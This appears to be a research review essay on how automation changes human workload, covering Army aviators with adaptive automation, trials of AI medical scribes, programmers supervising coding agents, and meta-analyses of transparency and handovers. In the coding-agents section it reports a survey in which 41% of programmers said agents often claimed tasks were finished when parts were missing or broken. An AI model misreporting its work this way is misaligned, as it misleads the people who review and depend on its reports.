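With forced handovers, average comprehension was 0.57 with the transparent display and 0.70 with the opaque one. With voluntary handovers, the difference was only 0.03. One reason may be that aviators could use the panel's information when they had a decision to make. Someone deciding whether to hand over the radio might want to know that the system predicts a busy few seconds. With forced handovers, the same graph explained a change the aviator could do nothing about.

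Voluntary handovers raised comprehension with both displays, from an average of 0.64 to 0.84. Vogl and colleagues attribute this to aviators being able to prepare for a voluntary handover, whereas they have to catch up after a forced one. The choice of questions may also have contributed. The report's example of a comprehension question is which tasks the automation had handled during the previous round, and people presumably remember this better if they pressed the switches themselves. Knowing this is useful, but it is narrower than understanding the whole situation.

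However, aviators scored higher with forced handovers on questions about perception, such as which lights were on (an average of 0.64 compared with 0.56). Perhaps deciding about handovers took some of their attention away from the tasks.

The radio task gives a more practical reason to prefer voluntary handovers. The average score on the radio task was 69 with voluntary handovers and 44 with forced ones. An aviator who is entering a frequency can delay a voluntary handover until the frequency is in, but a forced one may interrupt the entry.

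Vogl and colleagues also concluded that voluntary handovers increased trust. Their main evidence was that aviators spent less time looking at tasks the automation was handling. For the fuel task, for instance, the figure was about 13% with voluntary handovers and 26% with forced ones. As with the Utah commuters, less watching could mean justified confidence or neglect. The automation's target score on the fuel task was only 80%, so aviators had a reason to monitor it.

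Neither voluntary nor forced handovers clearly reduced workload. People can choose a convenient moment for a voluntary handover, but they also have to decide when to make it. A forced handover spares them that decision but can surprise them. These effects might cancel out.

The ratings may also change little with this kind of help. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (2025), Ranes, Vogl and Atchley gave 17 military aviators a version of the same test. Using automation for an extra 10% of the time raised the task score by about one point but did not change how heavy the workload felt (p = .957). The aviators may have put the effort they saved into the remaining tasks. If automation that does part of the job leaves the ratings unchanged, an extra panel could easily leave them unchanged too.

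The same aviators were more likely to accept the system's suggestions when their workload was high. This is encouraging because voluntary handovers would be of little use if busy people ignored the suggestions.

### What the panel took away from the other tasks

Vogl and colleagues' general idea, that an explanation can compete with the work it is supposed to support, is still plausible. The aviators' eye movements provide the best evidence for it. With the transparent display, they looked back at the drifting circle about 19% less often and at the fuel tanks about 12% less often. Both differences were statistically significant, and neither depends on the confusing minus signs. The panel gave the aviators something else to look at. Wickens's theory of separate mental resources predicts this kind of competition, since the panel and three of the four tasks all required vision.

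Yet scores on the circle and fuel tasks did not clearly fall. Perhaps the aviators had been looking at those tasks more often than they needed to, or used their remaining glances better. Average scores can also hide this sort of harm, as in the lights task.

Vogl, McCurry and colleagues (2024), in *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery*, give a formula for scoring speed on that task. With a limit of five seconds, it is:

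score = (5 − response time) / 5 × 100

An aviator who responds in one second scores 80. If the aviator spends a tenth of the time looking at the panel, in one-second glances, and notices no lights during them, one light in ten will come on during a glance. The aviator will respond to those lights half a second later on average, which lowers the score on them by 10 points and the overall average by only one. In a real cockpit, the occasional delay would matter only if the light was urgent, when it could matter a great deal.

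The time available is therefore probably one of the main differences between the two experiments. The ship's planned track covers 18 minutes, so a navigator who spends ten extra seconds reading the reasons uses less than 1% of that. An aviator who did the same would miss any light that came on in the first five seconds. Van de Merwe and colleagues advise developers to take care before using their approach where time is critical.

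The navigators also had only one task, which was to understand the system's plan, so every part of the display could help them. For the aviators, understanding the automation was useful only if it helped them with the lights, radio, circle and fuel. The extra screens in the third Halden experiment may have had a similar drawback, since they showed the agent's progress rather than the plant.

Adding equipment to a busy cockpit can lower pilots' workload. In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, Smith and Schnell (2026) had pilots do other combat tasks during real flights while simulated autonomous agents appeared to control the aircraft. An "attention calibration system", meant to help pilots divide their attention between the automation and their other tasks, improved their performance and lowered their workload. This aid was of a different kind from the Army's panel,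 so the two results do not conflict. Together, they suggest that designers of busy cockpits should consider when pilots need to look at the automation as well as what they will see.

### How far the Army result applies

The test did not reproduce the aviators' professional work. Vogl, McCurry and colleagues designed their version for general research, and they say one advantage of such tests is that people who are not pilots can easily understand and do the tasks. The aviators' experience of scanning instruments may have helped them, but they could not use their knowledge of how an aircraft behaves. The navigators, however, judged collision situations of the kind they had trained to handle.

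The aviators also had little time to get used to the panel. After reaching a minimum score on the basic tasks, they had four short practice runs, one for each combination, and then spent 20 minutes with each display in the experiment. In one of the drone experiments, the benefit of the fuller display appeared only later in the session. With more experience, users of the Army's panel might read it at a glance or find that they can usually ignore it.

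Another reason for caution is that the researchers compared 27 measures of workload, awareness and trust across four conditions. They adjusted the tests of single measures for the number of measures, which makes those results more trustworthy, but the ranking of the conditions depends on which measures count for most. The opaque display with voluntary handovers had the best comprehension and the lowest workload ratings during the runs. The transparent display with voluntary handovers had the lowest NASA-TLX score and better multitasking, radio performance and projection. The averages are therefore much clearer evidence for voluntary handovers than for the opaque display.

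Vogl and colleagues recommend that Army aircraft use opaque displays and voluntary handovers by default, with forced handovers only for emergencies. They would show the fuller information during training, rehearsals and quieter parts of a flight, or when a pilot asks for it.

This may be good advice for a graph of the pilot's own estimated workload, since few pilots would want to study one while landing in fog. But the experiment did not test a display that appears on demand, and asking for information is itself a small task. The drone students seemed to avoid most of that extra work when they could open the fuller display at any time.

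Applying the recommendation to everything a cockpit shows about its automation would be riskier. In a Boeing 757, for instance, a short label shows the autopilot's current mode. Pilots need this information to predict what the aircraft will do, and they can read it in a moment. Both displays in the Army experiment included the switches, which gave aviators the equivalent information. The experiment tested whether aviators should also see the reasons for each handover, on a separate panel, all the time.

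The same distinction could be useful on shore. A supervisor responsible for one ship would have time to read the full analysis of an approaching encounter, but with several ships, the analysis of one ship's turn would compete with the other ships for attention, much as the panel competed with the fuel tanks. Researchers could test this by having navigators supervise one ship and then several with the same displays, and measuring how long they take to notice a new danger on a ship they are not looking at.

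## Doctors and programmers checking work drafted by AI

The aviators in the Army experiment had five seconds to respond to a light, but a doctor or programmer can usually check an AI's draft at their own pace. Much of the recent evidence concerns AI scribes, which record a medical consultation and draft the note for the doctor to edit and sign. The doctor is still responsible for the note, so they have to check it for omissions, misinterpretations and invented details. In *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, Gong, Bang and Lee (2026) call this the "verification burden" and link it to Bainbridge's argument. Checking could take enough effort to cancel out the work saved by having the scribe write the draft.

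### Two randomised trials of AI scribes

Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 outpatient doctors at UCLA to one of two scribes, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to writing notes as usual. The trial lasted two months. Doctors rated their task load on four questions with a combined scale from 0 to 400. These are the changes relative to the doctors without a scribe:

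| Scribe | Time per note | Task load | 95% interval for task load |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAX Copilot | −1.7% | −39.9 | −71.9 to −7.9 |
| Nabla | −9.5% | −31.7 | −63.8 to +0.4 |

Task load fell by 8 to 10 points on a 100-point scale. The time savings were small. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, Nabla users cut their average time per note by 41 seconds, from four and a half minutes, but doctors without a scribe also cut theirs by 18 seconds.

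DAX Copilot did not clearly save time, yet its users reported at least as much relief as Nabla's. The scribe may spare doctors from having to listen and memorise details for the note at the same time. Doctors who had hoped for a scribe and got one may also have rated their work more favourably, since everyone knew which group they were in.

Doctors used the scribes in about a third of visits, so the trial tested the effect of having a scribe available rather than using one in every visit. Doctors may have chosen the visits where they expected the draft to be easy to fix.

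Doctors in the trial reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", most commonly omissions and wrong pronouns. The trial also recorded one mild safety incident. Such reports include only the errors that doctors noticed.

The second trial, *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026), followed 66 clinicians at the University of Wisconsin for 24 weeks. A third of them got the scribe in week 1, a third in week 7 and the rest in week 13, so those still waiting served as the comparison. The clinicians used the scribe much more than the UCLA doctors did, for a median of 71% of notes.

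Cheng (2026), in *Ambient artificial intelligence effectively reduced work exhaustion among healthcare providers*, reports that burnout, a main outcome, and task load, a secondary one, both fell. The burnout score dropped by 0.44 on a scale that Afshar and Baumann's slides give as 1 to 5. Clinicians also spent about 20 minutes less on notes per working day. They seemed to work less outside normal hours too, but that result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers removed the most extreme 3% of observations.

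The Wisconsin team scored 7,966 notes for quality, apparently with a language model as the judge. Accuracy averaged 4.44 out of 5 and thoroughness 4.57. The typical note therefore seems good, but a doctor has to read every note to find the few bad ones.

### An immediate fall

Neither trial found an initial rise in workload. In Wisconsin, the benefits for burnout did not clearly change over time. But the surveys seem to have been about six weeks apart, so they could have missed a difficult first few days.

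In a smaller experiment, reported in *Impact of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Cognitive Load*, Hudson and colleagues (2025) had 40 clinicians work one clinic session with an AI scribe and a comparable one without, in random order. After each session, the clinicians rated mental demand, time demand and effort. Gong and colleagues give the combined scores as 221 without the scribe and 118 with it. They call this a 60.7% reduction, but the two scores give 47%. Either is a very large drop, and unless the clinicians had practised with the scribe beforehand, they benefited almost immediately.

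This is quite unlike the experience of the pilots who found the Boeing 767 more demanding for their first six months. A doctor new to an AI scribe has little to learn, because they talk to the patient as before and then edit text in a familiar format. The scribe has no modes, and its draft has no effect until the doctor signs it.

Practice may still help with other kinds of AI. In *AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness*, clinicians rated assessments as slightly less demanding when they had an AI-generated report than when they had ordinary referral information (3.5 versus 3.9 on a scale from 0 to 6). The difference was larger for clinicians who had done more assessments with such reports. These clinicians may have learned to use the reports, or used them often because they liked them, as with the Tesla owners.

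The effect of practice is harder to measure with AI than with a cockpit because the software keeps changing. Afshar and Baumann warn that nobody can guarantee that an AI scribe works the same way in week 15 as in week 2, since the vendor can update it without notice. If workload falls over several months, the cause could be the doctor's learning or improvements to the scribe.

### Workload questions that leave out the checking

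Some of the reported relief may come from how researchers word their questions. Olson and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, asked clinicians how mentally demanding writing their notes was, how rushed it was, and how hard they had to work at it. A doctor whose software writes the notes could truthfully answer "not very" to all three and still find checking them tedious. Gong and colleagues found 21 studies of workload or burnout among health workers using AI, and none used a validated questionnaire to measure the burden of checking.

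*The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026), a study of 14 emergency departments, comes closer because it recorded how long clinicians spent editing. It compared each clinician's AI-assisted notes with the same clinician's conventional ones. Clinicians spent about as long revising the AI's drafts as they spent revising their own, not counting the time they took to write their own first versions. They also typed 722 fewer characters per note when using AI, which saves about three and a half minutes at 200 characters a minute, so the total work on a note probably fell.

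The same study reported that NASA-TLX scores fell by 40 points out of 100, but this figure is hard to trust. Of 329 clinicians, 25 answered the survey before the scribe was introduced and 15 answered eight weeks afterwards, and the two groups were mostly different people. Clinicians used the scribe for only 8.6% of notes, so the few who replied may have been its keenest users.

Doctors can also overestimate the time they save. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, computer logs showed that frequent users saved an average of 13.6 minutes a day on notes, or a little over an hour in a five-day week. Most clinicians reported saving hours a week outside the clinic. These figures cover different groups and partly different work, but the gap resembles the one between Tesla owners' ratings and their response times. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical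 Practice* describes a comparison of 8,581 clinicians, which found that adopting a scribe saved 16 minutes of documentation per eight scheduled hours. That figure does not measure how demanding the remaining minutes were.

### A draft seven times as long

In one small trial, checking an AI draft may have taken as much work as the draft saved. At Yale, medical instructors watch students interview actors playing patients, give the students spoken feedback, and then write it up. In *Ambient AI Scribes to Create Educational Feedback Notes for Medical Students*, Talwalkar, Chartash and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13 instructors either to write the feedback themselves or to edit an AI summary of what they had said.

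Instructors who wrote their own feedback averaged 47 on the NASA-TLX, and those who edited the AI's averaged 54. With 13 people, this difference could easily be chance, and the interval runs from 8 points lower with AI to 23 points higher. Talwalkar and colleagues describe the result as "no observed increase in instructor effort", which is generous given that the average was seven points higher with AI. The result doesn't establish that workload increased, but it makes a large reduction unlikely.

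The AI group had a clumsier procedure because they had to run each transcript through a second program. The median AI draft was also 344 words long, while instructors working alone wrote about 46. Reading the AI draft once at 240 words a minute takes 86 seconds, longer than the 69 seconds it takes to type the short version at 40 words a minute. Students got better feedback from the AI group, with a median quality score of 3 out of 5 instead of 2. The AI seems to have improved the feedback more than it reduced the instructors' effort.

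One of the researchers checked eight drafts against the transcripts. Of 117 points of feedback, the AI had misrepresented eight and invented two. When the instructors edited the drafts, they removed seven of the eight misrepresentations but left in both inventions, even though they had given the feedback themselves.

### Alerts and second opinions

A scribe takes over one of the doctor's tasks, but software that offers a diagnosis or a warning often leaves the doctor's task in place and adds an opinion to assess. Gong and colleagues describe a children's emergency department where NASA-TLX scores rose from 43 to 57 after it introduced AI alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Radiologists in a German hospital took 23.1 minutes to read prostate scans with AI assistance and 15.7 minutes without it, with no significant change in rated workload. Like the operators in Ephrath's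 experiment, they also had to check the computer.

Advice does not always add work. Doctors and nurses who managed simulated cases of massive blood loss rated their workload at 57.1 with a computer aid and 64.5 with paper guidance. The aid replaced guidance they would have had to consult anyway, whereas a sepsis alert interrupts staff who may not have been considering sepsis.

### Programmers supervising coding agents

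Besides drafting code, AI coding agents edit files, run commands and work through a task in many steps, occasionally stopping to ask for permission. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park (2026) observed 19 experienced programmers and divided their supervision of agents into seven stages. The demands were spread across the stages, and programmers coped by putting more effort into planning, having other agents do some of the supervising, and saving instructions for reuse.

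In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 programmers how demanding this supervision was. The researchers used their own questions rather than NASA-TLX. Of the respondents, 83% said that agents reduced their workload and 72% that agents reduced the mental effort of their tasks. Yet 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding, and half of all respondents reported both a reduction and this level of demand.

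These answers are compatible if the work now takes less time but is more intense. Suppose a task used to take six hours at an average intensity of 50 out of 100, and now takes two hours of checking at 80. The total workload, measured as hours times intensity, falls from 300 to 160, but the programmer works harder during those two hours than before. One respondent wrote that moving from writing code to reviewing it "changes how engineering fatigue feels over a long work week".

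The survey covered only current users, so it left out anyone who had given up on agents because they were too tiring. Respondents also gave a general impression, and programmers' impressions of AI have been wrong before. In a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. METR's follow-up in February 2026 found signs of a real speed-up, but METR considered the data unreliable because many programmers were holding back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Both studies measured speed, so neither shows whether the work had become less demanding.

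### Twice the output, with less review

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double programmers' output within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the company's programmers using records of their pull requests. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews.

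| Measure | Early in the study | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active programmer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by software | 19% | 84% |

The company reached its target, but He and colleagues attribute only part of the rise to each programmer's own use of AI. They estimate that this use multiplied output by about 1.5. The gain was around 12% when a programmer first adopted the tools, and it grew with use. That looks like learning, although productive programmers may have used AI more.

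The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer faced about twice as many. He and colleagues measured output and review records, not mental workload, but the records suggest how reviewers coped. If the figures cover roughly the same period, the number of pull requests with a commented review grew by

3.1 × 21 / 39 = 1.7 times

or about 1.1 times per reviewer. This fits their finding that the median reviewer went on writing comments on about three a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful checking, and most of the extra code went to software or got a quick approval. A NASA-TLX survey of these reviewers might therefore have found no change at all.

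The lighter review did no obvious damage, since programmers did not later reverse a larger share of changes. Reversals are a crude measure of quality, though, and would not reveal code that works today but is hard to maintain.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific users of AI may have caused it.

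People can also check an agent's code carefully without checking its actions closely. Among Wu and colleagues' respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often let agents take at least one type of action, such as running a risky command or reading sensitive files, without looking closely at the request. The share among the other respondents was 67%, which was not significantly different.

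### What makes a draft cheap or costly to check

A doctor editing a note can check it against their memory of the conversation they have just heard, while a programmer reviewing an agent's code has no memory of the choices behind it and must reconstruct them. Wu and colleagues' respondents rated understanding and reviewing code they had not written as very or extremely demanding more often than any other activity (59%). This difference in memory probably explains much of the difference between the doctors' relief and the programmers' mixed feelings. A doctor who leaves the day's drafts until evening would therefore lose part of the advantage.

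Omissions are much harder to notice than errors such as a wrong pronoun because, as *For the record* points out, the checker has to recognise something that isn't there. The same review cites evidence that human editing cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, so checking is well worth doing. But it takes time. Clinicians in one simulation needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, about as long as the UCLA doctors had spent on a whole note before they had a scribe.

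Code drafted by AI can also have omissions. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 41% of programmers said agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken, and 51% had difficulty spotting problems in code that looked plausible. Programmers have an advantage over doctors because they can run the code. An automated test can expose a broken function in seconds without anyone reading it, but only if somebody thought to test for that fault. Only 38% of respondents reported relying on automated tests when they reviewed an agent's code.

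Longer drafts take more work to check, and with AI they take almost no effort to produce. More than half of the programmers found it difficult to review changes that were large or spread over several files. Shorter drafts would help, as long as the software does not leave out what matters.

Showing how the AI reached its result can make checking less work. In *AgentStepper* (2026), people looking for faults in coding agents rated their workload lower on all three tasks with a tool that let them go through the agent's work step by step than without it. The drone experiments had a similar result when a display showed the software's workings as well as its scores. But the largest differences in the coding experiment were in frustration and in how successful people felt, so the tool may have helped mainly by getting them to the answer. Its users were also trying to find out why an agent had gone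 wrong, so every step was potentially useful. A programmer who only wants to know whether the finished code is safe to accept might find that the same record adds to their reading.

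## Pooled studies and the conditions that raise or lower workload

Automation made work feel easier for rail signallers, Tesla owners and doctors with AI scribes, but not for students choosing drone missions or newcomers to Autopilot. The jobs, the people or chance could explain the differences. Pooling many experiments is one way to find out.

In *Teaming With Technology*, Johnson (2025) builds on a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues. They combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Students took part in 14 of them.

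The original papers rarely gave effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues worked with ranks. In each experiment they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and again by result, with tied ranks for conditions that did not differ significantly. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation that runs from −1 to 1. Without ties, it is

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

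An experiment with four degrees of automation has six pairs to compare. If workload falls at every step, the higher degree has the lower workload in all six pairs, and tau is −1. If the higher degree has the higher workload in one pair, tau is (1 − 5) / 6, or −0.67.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
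| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Performance on side tasks while it works | 8 | 0.29 |
| Workload ratings | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

With more automation, operators generally performed better in routine work and worse after the automation broke down. Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall further. It supports Bainbridge's argument that automation can leave operators less prepared to take over when they have to.

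The workload results were much less consistent. Ratings fell with more automation in six experiments, rose in two and showed no correlation in four. The published table gives p = 0.056 for the average fall, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. But the t-value beside it, −1.284, corresponds to a one-tailed p of about 0.11 with 12 experiments, so the evidence for a fall is weaker than the published p-value implies. Better performance on side tasks would also suggest spare capacity, but five of the eight experiments that measured this found no improvement.

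The lumberjack effect was strongest when the automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do. For those comparisons, the average tau for performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but judging by the published table, only two experiments contributed to that figure. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people stay aware of the situation by choosing actions themselves.

### Automation that changes its share of the work

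Johnson pooled 35 studies of adaptive automation, which takes over tasks or hands them back as conditions change, like the Army aviators' system. The effects are in Hedges' g, which is close to Cohen's d, and positive numbers mean an improvement:

| Outcome | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |

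If NASA-TLX scores had a spread of 20 points, the workload benefit would be about 10 points. That is a useful reduction, but its cause is unclear because some of the studies compared adaptive automation with manual work and others compared it with automation that never changed. A comparison with manual work mostly measures the benefit of having any automation. Johnson does not list the 35 studies or give their separate results, so readers can't check how many were of each kind.

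The benefit seems to depend on what triggers the system. Johnson found the strongest gains when the system responded to signs of the operator's state, such as high workload, and the smallest and least consistent gains when it responded to poor performance. In experiments by Sauer and colleagues, switching triggered by poor performance sometimes increased workload, fatigue and anxiety, perhaps because operators worried about losing control after every mistake.

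The pooled studies provide almost no evidence on learning. Only two had people do the task by hand afterwards to see whether their skills had suffered. One found no difference between adaptive and fixed support, and the other suggested a slight decline after adaptive support.

### Reviews of transparency

Van de Merwe and colleagues sorted their 17 experiments by what the participants had to do:

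| Participants' job | Experiments | Effect of transparency on workload |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the automation's proposals | 6 | No change |
| Supervise it and step in | 5 | Usually lower, but higher in one |
| Only watch it | 6 | Mixed |

Workload rose in two experiments and fell or did not change in the others. In one of the two, the evidence for a rise was that participants' eyes rested longer on the fuller display, which could simply mean that it had more to read. Two of the papers that reported a reduction came from one group and used similar drone tasks, so counting papers overstates how many independent teams found a benefit.

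The review also excluded technical reports and other work outside peer-reviewed journals and conferences. Experiments that find no effect are more likely to appear only in such work, so excluding it may have biased the results in favour of transparency. In 71% of the experiments, the participants had no expertise in the task.

*Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023) is a larger review, covering 81 studies. Other researchers cite it as evidence that transparency can help people use automation more accurately without taking longer or feeling a higher workload.

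Rajabiyazdi (2023), in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, was less convinced that clearer displays help. Of 46 suitable experiments, 24 measured workload, but Rajabiyazdi pooled only task performance, from ten experiments. Those ten compared a display with another that added exactly one type of information, such as the automation's reasons. The pooled result did not establish an average benefit to performance. Rajabiyazdi's maintenance experiment showed no measurable effect on workload.

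Rajabiyazdi also asked what would happen if a designer added transparency to a new system. That question calls for a prediction interval, which allows for differences between displays as well as uncertainty about the average. Suppose the average benefit is 0.2 with a standard error of 0.1, and the true effects of different displays have a standard deviation of 0.4. The 95% interval for the average is about 0.2 ± 0.2, which suggests a benefit. For the next display, it is

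0.2 ± 1.96 × √(0.1² + 0.4²), or about −0.6 to 1.0

Different versions of transparency have produced contradictory results even in similar settings, according to TorCHI, a group that hosted a talk by Rajabiyazdi. A designer who relies on the average result could therefore still build a display that does harm.

### Why the reviews reach different conclusions

The reviews did not all try to answer the same question:

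| Review | Studies | Method | Finding on workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| van de Merwe and colleagues | 17 | Counting results in each direction | Higher in two, otherwise lower or unchanged |
| Sargent and colleagues | 81 | Partly statistical | No added workload, as others summarise it |
| Rajabiyazdi | 10 of 46 | Averaging effects | Not pooled |
| Tatasciore and colleagues | 5 | Averaging effects | Slightly lower |

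Rajabiyazdi's doubts are about performance, so they don't contradict the claim that transparency has no effect on workload or lowers it slightly. A display could easily make decisions less tiring without making them more accurate.

Counting significant results can also lead to a different conclusion than averaging the effects in the same data. As with the drone experiments, a small benefit may not be significant in any single study but become clear when researchers pool several. Someone who only counted the significant results would probably conclude that transparency makes no difference.

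The meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues has some of this weakness too, because it treated every non-significant difference as a tie. It also gave a 2-point difference in workload the same weight as a 40-point one if both were significant.

Averaging can hide large effects that cancel out. Vasta and Biondi's average for driving was close to zero, but ratings and response times showed opposite effects. An average is easier to interpret when the experiments are alike, as they were for Tatasciore and colleagues. *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* describes another drone experiment in which a fuller display reduced perceived workload, but neither result shows whether other kinds of display would do the same.

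### Four kinds of work that automation creates

The pooled results make more sense if automation removes some work and adds other work, in amounts that vary from job to job. The added work in the cases has four main sources:

| Source of workload | What practice can reduce | What needs redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Effort spent on harmless, familiar behaviour | Rare errors that operators must still look for |
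| Operating the interface | Searching for the right page or button | Unnecessary steps, typing and waiting |
| Understanding the system | Surprise at behaviour that follows a pattern | Hidden modes, complicated rules and frequent changes |
| Switching control | Hesitation over a familiar takeover | Sudden handovers and unclear signals |

Monitoring can get easier because people learn what they can ignore or because they check less, and it is unclear which happened to the Utah commuters. Practice is unlikely to make people good at watching for something that almost never happens. Shorter monitoring periods, or giving the operator some of the work back, might help more.

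The amount of monitoring can also depend on how much the machine produces. A programmer may become faster at reading AI-written code but lose that gain if the agent writes twice as much. Shorter drafts and automated tests reduce how much the programmer has to check.

Much of pilots' initial difficulty with the Boeing 757 and 767 probably came from operating the interface. Practice reduced how much they had to search it, but not how much they had to type. A redesigned computer could take over the typing, as in Gil and colleagues' simulator study.

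Doctors using AI scribes had no comparable period of difficulty in the trials, perhaps because they had so little to operate. An initial rise in workload therefore seems more likely when a system has a complicated new interface than when it produces a familiar kind of output. The French air traffic controllers would be a good group to test this on.

Operators also need a mental model of the system, an understanding of how it works that lets them predict what it will do. The rail signallers had to guess which train the software would send first. Practice helps with such guesses if the software is consistent, but operators can't get experience of situations that have never arisen. The automation still surprised the very experienced pilots Hutchins and colleagues studied. Software updates can also make part of an operator's knowledge out of date, a particular problem with AI tools that change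 every few months.

A fall in one source of workload can offset a rise in another, so researchers who want to explain a change in workload have to record what operators are doing as well as how hard they find it.

### The cost of switching control

A change of control can add work even when the new arrangement is easier than the old one, because the operator has to notice the change, work out who is now responsible for what, and adjust. Rowan (2023), in *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences*, measured this at the US Naval Postgraduate School.

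Forty people, nearly all military personnel, did the same kind of four-part test as the Army aviators. The task of keeping the drifting circle on target switched between manual and automatic control every five minutes, so each 20-minute run had three switches. Participants rated their workload once a minute, and Rowan recorded their heart rates and pupil sizes.

Automation made the work easier overall. The average rating was 37% when the computer kept the circle on target and 51% when the participant did. But pupils were larger after a switch than before it. The difference was statistically significant when Rowan compared the 5, 15 or 30 seconds on each side of the switch, but not when the comparison covered a minute or more.

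Rowan concluded that switching can raise workload for up to 30 seconds, but the effect could be much shorter. Each longer window included the first five seconds after the switch, so a brief increase in pupil size during those seconds could have raised the average for the full 30. Comparing seconds 0 to 5 with seconds 5 to 10, and so on, would show when pupils returned to normal.

The other measures are inconclusive. Test scores did not change detectably around the switches, perhaps because the software recorded them only every five seconds. Workload ratings differed between manual and automatic control in the half-minute around a switch, but Rowan did not report a general rise from before a switch to after it.

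Still, 15 of the 40 people did not immediately notice that automatic control had started, despite extra training and six visible or audible cues. Adding more cues may not help people who are already busy looking and listening. Rowan recommends making the important cues stand out and giving operators time to adjust during a handover.

The cost of switching puts a limit on how often a system should step in. Suppose automation saves 14 points of workload while it is on, and each switch adds 14 points for 30 seconds. Turning it on and off again costs

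2 × 30 × 14 = 840 point-seconds

The automation has to stay on for 840 / 14 = 60 seconds to break even. The size of the surge is a guess, because pupil measurements don't convert into workload ratings. Still, a system that reacts to every brief rise in workload could do more harm than good.

### When the automation fails

Operators have more to do after losing automation than after gaining it. *Transition Behavior of Mental Load and Performance When Automation Level Changes*, by Wei and Wieringa, reports an older experiment on such losses at Delft University of Technology. Six students kept 12 connected parts of a simulated system at their target settings. In four sessions, some of the automatic controls stopped working after nine minutes, and the students had to take over.

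The students rated their mental load every six minutes, on a scale that runs to 150. The middle rating covered three minutes before the failure and three minutes after it. Wei and Wieringa assumed that the rating was a simple average of the two halves and that the first half had been as demanding as the opening six minutes. They could then estimate the load just after the failure:

load after failure = 2 × middle rating − opening rating

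These are the students' average ratings, with the estimates beside them:

| Session | Opening rating | Middle rating | Estimated load just after failure | Final rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29.7 | 63.8 | 98.0 | 78.3 |
| 4 | 69.5 | 88.8 | 108.2 | 91.3 |
| 5 | 71.3 | 85.2 | 99.0 | 98.8 |
| 6 | 48.5 | 76.2 | 103.8 | 83.3 |

The estimates suggest that workload peaked sharply, then eased within nine minutes in three of the four sessions. By then it was about what Wei and Wieringa would have expected had the students worked with that little automation from the start.

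But nobody rated the peak itself, and the middle ratings were all lower than the final ones, so the peak depends on the assumption that both halves counted equally in the middle ratings. People often remember recent minutes best. If the three minutes after the failure made up 70% rather than 50% of the middle rating in session 3, the estimated load would be about 78 and the peak would disappear.

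Performance offers some independent support. It fell in all four sessions when the automation failed and partly recovered in three, but with only six students the recovery was not statistically significant. The students knew when the failure would come and which controls would stop working, and they didn't have to diagnose anything. An unexpected failure in a real plant would presumably demand more of its operators.

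Regular training in takeovers could shorten the adjustment. Operators rarely get that practice in ordinary use because reliable systems seldom fail. Designers can also let operators choose when to take over if there is time, as the Army aviators could with voluntary handovers. In an emergency, the best designers can do may be to show operators which tasks have been handed over and what needs attention first.

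### When extra information saves more work than it creates

A display is most likely to reduce workload if it gives operators information they would otherwise have to work out. The marks beside the nuclear plant's equipment did this, and so did the displays of the software's workings in the drone experiments. The Army panel did not, because it showed the aviators nothing about their four tasks.

A display may save time only occasionally, but looking at it takes time throughout the day. For example, a plant operator who glances at a new panel 30 times an hour, for two seconds each time, would spend 60 seconds an hour looking at it. If the panel saves 40 seconds of diagnosis whenever something goes wrong, the operator would gain 20 seconds overall in an hour with two upsets and lose 60 seconds in an hour with none. On a quiet day the panel would not reduce the operator's work, though it could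 still be worthwhile if it kept the operator aware of the plant.

Operators need less effort to check information placed beside the equipment, because they would look there anyway. Van de Merwe and colleagues say the separate screens may explain why the third Halden experiment found no benefit.

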